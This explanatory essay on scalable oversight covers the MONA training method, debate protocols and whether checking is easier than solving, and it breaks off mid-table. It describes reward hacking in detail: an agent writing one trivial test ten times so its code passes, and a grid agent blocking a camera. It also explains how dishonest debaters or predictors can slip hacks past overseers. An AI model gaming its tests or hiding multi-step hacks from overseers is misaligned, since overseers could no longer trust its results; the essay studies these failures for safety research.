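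Neither of those models had trained against the other. If a developer rewarded a prover for getting past such a checker, the prover could earn reward by writing about things the checker cannot assess, which would defeat the purpose of the game. A sneaky prover would expose this weakness, and the verifier could learn to reject whatever it cannot follow. It would then also reject correct solutions that need knowledge it lacks, unless the translator could supply that knowledge in a form the verifier can check.

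## Rewarding only plans the overseer can foresee

In a prover-verifier game, training has partly failed if the verifier rejects correct solutions that it cannot follow. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) impose a similar limit on purpose. They train an AI agent so that it has a reason to learn a long plan only if an overseer can see in advance why each step should help. This should keep the agent from learning harmful plans that nobody could have recognised, though it will also miss some excellent plans that nobody could have foreseen.

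The harmful plans are multi-step reward hacks, in which at least two of the agent's steps are each necessary but not sufficient for the undeserved reward. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward, but they can do this only if they notice the bad behaviour. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to work even if the overseer never recognises the hack.

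### The change to the objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to high rewards later. Let sᵢ be the situation at step i and aᵢ the action the agent takes there. Training looks for the action that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ],

where r is the reward, γ the discount on later rewards and E the average over what might happen next. The bracket gives the agent its foresight. It also makes disabling the sensor worthwhile, because the later reward counts in favour of the earlier step.

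MONA removes the bracket and puts the overseer's forecast in its place. Training now looks for the action that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward, which is often zero until the task is finished. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can split each recorded attempt into single-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run the usual training algorithm.

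Process supervision does not by itself make this change. A developer can label every step and still train on the sum of the rewards, so that an early step gets credit for the rewards of later ones. In the discussion below a summary of the work by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one of the authors treats giving feedback on the process as a largely separate choice from counting later rewards towards earlier steps.

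Gaps in the overseer's understanding do more harm when later rewards are cut off. With potential-based shaping, a model that loses reward at a step the judge rates poorly gets it back by the end of the solution. Under MONA, later success cannot make up for the overseer's low approval of a step.

But a step in MONA is usually much larger than a line of working. It ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it might be one turn of a conversation or an entire mathematical solution. If a program checks the final answer and the whole solution counts as one step, MONA places no limit on how the model reasons. The limit applies to sequences of actions, such as a research project or a series of business decisions, where the overseer has to approve each action before seeing where it leads.

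The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Suppose the overseer waits for the result before judging. The agent disables the sensor, a high score follows, and the overseer approves the step without knowing why the score is high. Training then reinforces the step for its consequences, even though the short horizon was supposed to prevent that. The overseer may therefore consult forecasts, other models, lengthy research or the agent's explanation, but not the outcome. This excludes labels like Math-Shepherd's, which depend on how often a model reaches the right answer from a given step.

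### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar's team tested MONA on a programming task called Test-driven Development, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In the first step, the model reads a problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In the second step, it writes the program. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash grades the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions include nothing about how much of the problem the tests cover. The program's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, with a small penalty for long code. The task represents situations where developers rely on an AI system to help measure its own performance.

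Gemini could already solve problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same rewards for both. The only difference was whether the program's score also counted as credit for writing the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the observed reward, which depends on the model's own tests, but did worse on separate high-quality tests not used in training.

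The hypothetical scores in the table show why. The experiment gave the grade for the tests one-tenth the weight of the program's score, and the table leaves out the smaller penalties.

| Tests | Grade for tests | Program's score | Ordinary reward for writing them | MONA reward for writing them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.095 + 0.80 = 0.895 | 0.095 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.085 + 1.00 = 1.085 | 0.085 |

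Ordinary training favours the easy test because it makes the second step easier, while MONA favours the varied tests because the grader slightly prefers them. With these weights, the grade can add at most 0.1 and the easy test gains 0.2 in the second step, so even the lowest possible grade for the easy test would not have changed the ordinary agent's preference. A heavier weight on the grade might have reduced hacking in the ordinary version too.

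MONA's advantage in the example also depends on the grader preferring the varied tests. The grader's instructions mentioned only correctness, but David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told Filan (2025) in a podcast interview that the grader probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, and that this was probably the main reason MONA avoided the trivial ones. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner expected that the model would still avoid trivial tests in such a version, because it would not be inclined to write them at first and training would not push it towards them. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

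Lindner defended the imperfect grader as a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. He expects that, more generally, the preparatory steps of a hack will tend to look strange for the task, so an overseer who doesn't suspect a hack will still score them a little lower than sensible alternatives. MONA's protection depends on this reaction, but the same reaction would also lower the score of a valid but unfamiliar step. An overseer who learned to approve strange steps more readily would lose some of the protection.

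MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the second step, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem. The penalty for long code discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

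### Longer horizons

A developer can allow some ordinary foresight by counting the rewards from the next M steps and using approval only for what lies beyond them. The agent then maximises

E[rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ⁻¹ rᴵ(s′, a′) + rᴬ(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the situation and action at the last of the M steps. With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole task it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

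The researchers varied M in Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world based on a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01, so a second box makes up for 100 extra moves. Episodes last at most 50 moves, so successfully blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes always scores higher than pushing in one.

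The researchers based approval on how well an agent that already performed the intended behaviour would do from each position, and added random noise to simulate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone, while agents with longer horizons learned to block it. With noisier approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

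Outside a simulation, a developer would not know where that intermediate horizon lies. In a modified version with four boxes, the safe horizon grew with the number of boxes needed to block the camera, so it depends on the complexity of a hack the developer may not have thought of. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

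MONA can also remove a hack the agent has already learned. When training began with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced this with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour gets the most reward, rather than just preventing the agent from discovering the hack.

Ordinary training does not always produce hacks for MONA to prevent. In an auction environment that the team left out of the main paper, two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. Agents with ordinary training explored several ways to collude but settled on bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did.

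None of these environments contains a good plan that the overseer could not have foreseen. In Camera Dropbox, the approval comes from an agent that already knows the best acceptable solution, and the only unforeseen plan that optimizing over a longer horizon can find is the hack. The experiments therefore measure what MONA prevents, but provide little evidence about how many useful unforeseen plans it would miss.

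### Six sources of approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from the safest to the least restrictive. The choice determines how surprising a plan can be and still earn reward. Their standard example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and understood that it was brilliant only after the game. The last column applies each source of approval to such a move.

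| Source of approval | What the overseer does | When Move 37 would earn approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, overseer continues | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | If they can see how they would use it |
| Prediction, agent continues | Predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | If they can see why it helps |
| Stronger predictor | Asks a prediction market or a research team | If the predictor sees its value |
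| Trial by the overseer | Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | If they do well from the new position |
| Trial by the agent | Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | If AlphaGo does well from there |
| Full outcome feedback | Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | If AlphaGo does well from there |

The first source of approval is, in effect, a judgment of whether the step would help the overseer finish the task. This is very restrictive, because the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan. The second requires only that the overseer can judge how useful the step is. The team used the second kind in its main experiments and expects it to be the right choice in many cases.

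A stronger predictor can approve plans that the overseer would not understand, but it may not share the overseer's aims. Traders in a prediction market might notice a hack, expect it to earn a high reward, and bid up the price of the step that prepares for it. The overseer would see only the high price and reward the hack without knowing it was there.

If the overseer judges a plan by trying it out, approval again depends on the plan's actual consequences, even when the agent does not carry out the rest of the plan. An agent might learn to take the first step of a hack and nudge whoever continues into completing it. On simulated loan applications, MONA kept a model from using information it was meant to ignore, but the misuse returned when approval was based on the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. If the agent itself runs the trial in a simulator, its incentives are nearly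 the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks. With full outcome feedback, MONA is identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A Go simulator reproduces the game exactly, so the agent could learn Move 37 through the fifth source at no risk. Go also has a perfectly specified reward, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward may be wrong, a strange plan's high score could reflect a discovery or a scoring error, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can always tell which. They left the question of which sources strike the best balance in realistic settings to later work.

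Even the safest sources depend on the overseer predicting correctly. Filan raised with Lindner an argument from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI system writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, pictures a finished book that will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda. The overseer has then rewarded the start of a harmful long-term plan, although the training was entirely short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to make each step look better than it is. However, it has no incentive to use one step to increase the reward for later ones.

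### Byrnes's case that the cost is very large

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, criticised the idea before the MONA paper appeared. He was responding to a version described by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and one of the MONA authors later confirmed it was the same idea. In that version, the AI thinks in isolation, up to a time limit, and then proposes a step. An auditor sometimes assesses the proposal before anyone carries it out, and the assessment affects only the thinking since the previous step.

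Byrnes agrees that this would stop training from gradually reinforcing unnoticed harmful actions. But he thinks an advanced AI trained this way might be unable to achieve anything significant, because at every step it would care only about how its next proposal looks to the auditor, not about whether the project succeeds.

One reason is that the auditor lacks the project's context. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what tempering temperature its factory uses for steel. This might be an excellent question, but the auditor would need to know a great deal about the design so far to recognise that. The auditor would have to pick the question out from thousands or even a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward, rather than just confirm that it is reasonable, because the AI has no reason to choose it other than the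 auditor's approval. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the auditor had done it alone, unless the audits are so thorough that they amount to redoing much of the work.

The auditor also can't tell what information the AI needs. In another of his examples, an AI developing a laser sensor for cars says it is unsure how to calculate a legal safety limit and proposes buying the relevant standard for $225. The AI may already know the answer and be claiming uncertainty because auditors like careful proposals, or it may be confused about something else that the auditor finds obvious. The auditor can only reward requests that seem likely to resolve an AI's confusion, whether or not they would resolve this AI's confusion.

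His remaining objection is that the AI will not take actions whose reasons people cannot follow, and he too uses Move 37 as the example. He writes that thorough AI-assisted audits would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

In drawing these conclusions, Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn in broadly the way he thinks a human brain does during a lifetime, by a kind of reinforcement learning (actor-critic and model-based) in which the system learns how the world works, how to act and how to predict rewards. He says that his view might not apply to AI built from language models, and that process supervision might not make the systems of his day any less capable, or might even make them more capable. He also worries that his objections might have good answers he did not look hard enough for.

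The assumption matters most for the aeroplane and the safety standard. A language model has learned from human writing what competent engineers ask their suppliers. If the auditor scores the useful question and a thousand similar ones equally, training does not push the model to stop asking the useful one. Lindner makes the same argument about trivial tests. A system that had learned to make proposals only from the auditor's scores would have no such habit. Even a language model could lose it in long training if some useless questions looked slightly better to the auditor. The objection about Move 37 applies however the AI is built, because the limit is what the overseer can foresee.

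In the discussion with Farquhar and colleagues, one author responded to the related worry that overseers make careless mistakes. An overseer of an agent that books restaurant tables might carelessly approve a click on "Menu". The agent would then go back, the overseer would approve that too, and the booking would take a little longer. The author also suggested showing the overseer each action's immediate result, and letting one step contain perhaps a hundred clicks. This answers the worry about carelessness but not the aeroplane example, because anyone overseeing a restaurant booking already understands the task.

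A commenter there proposed an arrangement that could supply the missing context. A weaker but more trusted model would do the project, and a stronger model would only advise it. Training would reward the stronger model for advice the weaker one approved of, regardless of how the project turned out. Unlike Byrnes's auditor, the weaker model would have the context that comes from doing the project, but it would still reject advice whose value it could not recognize.

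### How far an agent could exceed its overseer

Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained with MONA could still perform far beyond human level. It might work faster and at a larger scale than people can, or think of a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it should succeed. Their argument also relies on people being able to judge plans they could not have made, which needs separate evidence.

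They prove a more limited result. If the approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action, an agent that maximises the MONA objective perfectly will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it may choose actions that the expert could exploit but would not have thought of. The chances of winning in this Go example are hypothetical.

| Move | Would the expert choose it? | Chance if the expert plays on | Chance if the AI plays on |
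|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 50% | 60% |
| B | No | 55% | 62% |
| C | No | 40% | 70% |

An agent that imitates the expert plays A. An agent trained with MONA plays B, because the expert would win more often from there, and one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning plays C. An agent that found a move like B at every turn could become much stronger than the expert. But it would never learn C, which is strong only when a better player follows it up.

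The result assumes that the approval matches the expert's true chances. A human overseer has to estimate them, and if B looks so strange that the overseer puts its chances at 45%, the agent goes back to A. The agent's explanation could correct the estimate, although Farquhar and colleagues note that letting agents argue for their actions may also make single-step hacks more likely.

MONA's developers concede that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for MONA to reach, because the move's foresight surprised people. They also say that MONA will earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. In 2025, they judged that the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify this loss of reward, and recommended MONA mainly for future systems whose plans and outcomes people could no longer evaluate reliably. They made an exception for developers who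 cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust the available monitoring.

### A test with learned approval

Few people seem to have tested MONA since. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculated approval with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. One simple classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another predicted whether it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second.

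| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original team's data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval, original team's data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The low figure for intended behaviour may be poor evidence about learned approval, because Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Heath also ran most configurations only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The approval also used a classifier that had learned to recognise the hack, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer does not need to recognise it.

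To measure the loss of useful novelty, researchers would need a task that contains both a hack and an excellent plan that the overseer would not foresee. They could use chess endgames, with a program that looks only a few moves ahead as the overseer. An endgame table would show which of the moves the program rates poorly are the best. Researchers could add an exploitable flaw to the scoring, then compare the six sources of approval by how many of the surprising good moves each one preserves and how often the agent learns the hack.

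## Whether checking a step requires the ability to produce it

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Édouard Lucas had proved in 1876 that the number was not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. The factors were hard to find, but anyone who can multiply can check them without knowing how Cole found them. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible.

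In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning a piece of evidence that can be checked quickly. "Quickly" means that the certificate's length and checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. For example, 193,707,721 is a certificate that 2⁶⁷ − 1 has a factor between 2 and a billion, and checking it takes one division. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in similarly limited time without a certificate. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some certificates are easy to check but hard to find.

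A winning move from a chess endgame table has no known short proof. Suppose White can force checkmate on the eleventh move, and Black has five legal replies to each of the ten moves before it. A complete proof may have to cover 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, lines of play. Anyone who knows the rules can easily check one line, but no labeler could read them all. A labeler therefore has to trust the table or guess whether the move wins, but can label Cole's factors correctly even without being able to find them.

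### Valid, useful and sufficient

Most steps in a model's reasoning are harder to check than Cole's factors and easier than the chess move. The difficulty also depends on whether the labeler has to decide if a step is valid or if it is useful. Suppose a model factors x⁴ + 4 by first rewriting it as x⁴ + 4x² + 4 − 4x². Anyone can see that this step is valid, because the two new terms cancel. Its purpose becomes clear only on the next line, where the expression becomes (x² + 2)² − (2x)², a difference of two squares. To see that the step is useful, a labeler has to foresee at least part of the rest of the solution, which is much closer to being able to produce the step. Byrnes's auditor had this difficulty with the question about the bolt supplier.

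An argument can also fail to prove its conclusion even when every step is valid. Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and checks this for each n from 0 to 39. All forty calculations are right, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41². A labeler who approved each calculation separately would miss the mistake, because the argument never checks a case where the claim fails.

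Language models do make mistakes of this kind. *Hard2Verify* describes an Olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 began a proof by cases but covered only one case. Human experts caught both gaps, but a fairly strong open model used as a checker accepted both solutions. Step labels can also make a model's work look better than its full solutions are. More than half of Claude's steps in the benchmark were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

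### Questioning a stronger prover

A checker who cannot follow an argument may still be able to test whoever is making it. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red pen and a green pen that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. He hides the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the friend sees no difference, she can only guess, and she would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million. After twenty right answers in a row, the man has good reason to believe her, although he still can't see the difference.

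In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a disputed fact by questioning a prover. This works because the verifier makes random choices that the prover can't see, and because the right answers depend on the disputed fact. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier can use such questions to check any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the solution takes. But the prover may need enormous computing power to answer, and the problem must have an exact mathematical statement, which a business plan doesn't have.

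In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar idea for AI training, called debate. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person judges the result. In chess, for example, one model claims that a move wins for White and plays White's side, while the other chooses Black's replies. The judge sees a single line of play instead of ten million and only has to recognise checkmate. But if Black plays badly, White may win even though the move was not a winning one, so the judge has to trust that the model playing Black is strong enough.

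Debate can also narrow less formal disputes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one model writing a large change to a program while another looks for faults and claims that one function gives a wrong result. The dispute moves to one step of that function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

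These savings depend heavily on the debaters' computing power. In theory, debaters with unlimited power could convince a fast judge of anything that Shamir's method covers, and of even more if they can cross-examine each other. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) concludes that when the honest debater's power is limited, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater could verify with its own resources. Formally, the claims the judge can trust belong to the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may make random choices, so the overseer again needs reasonably short certificates.

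### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano reached this view after testing debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics problems. They fixed several weaknesses. For example, a dishonest debater could make only true claims that together suggested a false conclusion, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported that conclusion. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

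Cole's number gives a simple example. Imagine a debate in 1890, when mathematicians knew from Lucas's work that 2⁶⁷ − 1 had factors but not what they were. A number that is not prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, here about 12.1 billion. A dishonest debater who wants to show that the number is prime makes two claims:

- It has no factor between 2 and 100 million.
- It has no factor between 100 million and 12.2 billion.

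The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which. If the judge picks one to examine, the dishonest debater splits it into smaller ranges, and the same problem returns. Barnes and Christiano use a 617-digit number in their version. They don't think this trick would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why a proof like Lucas's is easier to check than a search for factors.

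The team was more worried about the physics debates, where dishonest debaters could build such arguments for every question the team studied. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

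A judge could refuse to accept any long argument whose conclusion depends on every step, but this would also exclude many honest arguments. Two honest arguments about the physics problems each contained about 30 claims when less than half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They also pointed out that experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer but can't write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. The experts' reasons may rest on concepts and experience that the layperson lacks.

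Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. In their protocol, a prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. This continues until a person can judge the remaining claim directly. When the prover correctly predicts the direction of an error in the estimate, it earns a reward proportional to the size of that error.

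Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and neither side knows which range contains a factor. The estimator gives each claim that a range is empty a 90% chance of being true. Whichever range the prover picks is probably empty, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding it. Under the old rules, a critic picking at random would have had a one-in-ten chance of following the flaw at each round, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of following it through three rounds.

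This protection also disadvantages honest provers, because an estimator can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims probabilities that are slightly too low. The honest prover is sure to win only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing.

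Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of changing. For a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion almost worthless if no two errors ever occur together.

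The protocol rejects a true claim if the prover can support it only with unstable arguments, because it can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. It could therefore reject an unfamiliar proof that depends on a long chain of steps, even when both models correctly classify the proof as valid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that formal proof could handle the mathematical parts of a debate, leaving the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

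The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists without using vastly more computation than the prover, but the proof constructs it using a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. The July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability that had caused an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem. It leaves training experiments with language models to later work.

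### Is checking easier in general?

Many AI researchers expect checking to be easier than producing in most cases. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a Sudoku puzzle and Instagram, which takes engineers years to build though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that even where people are bad at finding bugs, a second model can point out possible ones, and a person can confirm a bug much more easily than find it.

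In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth attributes the intuition that checking is easier than generating to looking at problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

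Several commenters disputed that the example matters for overseeing AI. They argued that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program and can send back any that is hard to check. One critic compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. If someone brings one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, the easiest response is to ask for a taller one. Another pointed out that the person who writes the program can also supply a proof that it stops, which the overseer can check.

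A defender of the post replied that checking becomes hard when someone is trying to fool the checker. They argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. The critic answered that an overseer may need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The critic added that, in software, an AI system can also look for the weakness and a person can check its claim, if necessary by testing whether the attack works. Another commenter objected that repeatedly fixing the problems an AI points out does not show that none remain.

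The critics have the stronger argument about false acceptance, as long as the overseer can tolerate rejecting whatever is hard to check. But this policy also excludes valid steps that are unfamiliar. Rejecting a solution does little harm when one that is easier to check is also easy to produce. If the only good solution to a problem has no short justification, an overseer who rejects it will get either a worse solution or none. The size of this loss depends on how often good solutions can also be made easy to check, which complexity theory does not settle.

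Whether someone who can produce an answer can also check one depends partly on how many answers are acceptable. An appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that if a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. If there are many right answers, producing one may be easier than deciding whether someone else's is right. A mathematics problem usually has one final answer but many valid solutions. A labeler who can solve it by the textbook method can therefore check a model's final answer, but may not be able to check the unfamiliar method that led to it.

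### Models as solvers and checkers

Experiments with language models give some idea of how closely the two abilities are connected. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off*, used 37 open models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured how much a verifier could help by calculating

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

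Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of accepted answers are right, 22 percentage points above the solver's 60%.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a related model had written. Checking helped most when the solver and verifier came from different model families, and the gain shrank as their solutions became more similar. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models may gain little from checking their own answers because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models but in only 1–2% of those from two older families.

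Checking also helped more with Sudoku and logic problems than with matrix multiplication, where it may require repeating the calculation, or factual recall, where it requires knowing the fact. This fits the idea of certificates, since a completed Sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it.

Verifier gain does not count false rejections. In the example, a verifier that accepted one correct answer in ten and no wrong ones would achieve the highest possible gain, 40 points, because the solver could keep trying until the verifier accepted something. Such a verifier may be acceptable for choosing an answer, but as a training reward it would penalise nine in ten correct attempts.

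*Hard2Verify* reports on valid and invalid steps separately, across 1,860 steps. The table gives rates calculated from the benchmark's published averages.

| Checker | Valid steps rejected | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 10% |

The weaker checkers approved almost everything. They were also roughly the models that were worse at solving such problems, so a checker may need some minimum solving ability. The best checker in the table rejected the most valid steps, but false rejection was not the main problem here. Training a weak checker to catch more errors might make it reject more valid steps. Giving it more time to reason may work better. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B raised its combined score for judging valid and wrong steps from 61 to 75 when it reasoned for longer.

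The benchmark's developers also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The developers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but it shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step. A checker that approved every step would be right about exactly the steps that were written correctly, so the two shares would be equal.

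Finding an error can be harder than solving the problem. In *Can Language Models Falsify* (2025), Sinha, Goel and colleagues collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked models for an input that would make each one fail. OpenAI's o3-mini found one for about 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied it could solve about 49% of the problems. Giving it a correct program for comparison hardly helped.

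The gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary mistakes, because Sinha and colleagues preferred programs whose errors had escaped the contest's own tests and removed those that random inputs could break. They also estimated the 49% from o3-mini's rating instead of measuring it on these problems, and all the models they tested date from early 2025 or before. The task required the models to produce an input that makes the program fail, not just judge whether the program was wrong. Such an input proves the program wrong and is easy to check by running the program, but it is hard to find.

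### Teaching a judge new ideas

Labelers can also learn, so if an unfamiliar method becomes recognisable after a few examples, a developer could teach it to them instead of losing it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any person.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that accompany particular plans, and called these patterns concepts. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Then they gave four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, chess positions that illustrated the concepts.

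Each player first chose a move in each of 12 or 16 positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculated lines for those positions. The player then chose moves in the same number of new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
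| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the players matched AlphaZero in 13 of 52 positions before studying its lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by one position. All four saw AlphaZero's lines, so we can't separate what they learned from the effects of practice or of easier positions in the final round. The researchers also chose concepts that seemed teachable, so we can learn little from the results about ideas that are hard to teach.

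The scores may understate how well the players learned to judge moves, because they had to find the moves themselves. Schut and colleagues noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. In one position from the first round, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop, provoking a pawn move that weakens the opponent's position. The grandmaster had moved the bishop to a more natural square, but saw the point of AlphaZero's choice after reading its lines and called the move "clever".

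Few labelers know their subject as well as grandmasters know chess, so teaching them a new method might take longer or fail. Learning from AlphaZero is also safer than learning from most models, because its results in games show that its judgment is better than a grandmaster's. If developers taught labelers to recognise an unsound new method, the labelers would learn to accept its errors.

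## What step labels show when the model is more capable than the labeler

A labeler who accepts errors as readily as valid steps gives labels that carry no information, however few valid steps they reject. What matters is the ratio

informativeness = (share of valid steps accepted) / (share of wrong steps accepted).

Statisticians call this ratio a likelihood ratio. Multiplying it by the odds that a step is valid before labeling gives the odds that the step is valid after a labeler accepts it. The table shows three hypothetical labelers judging steps that are equally likely to be valid or wrong.

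| Valid steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio | Chance of validity after acceptance | Chance of validity after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
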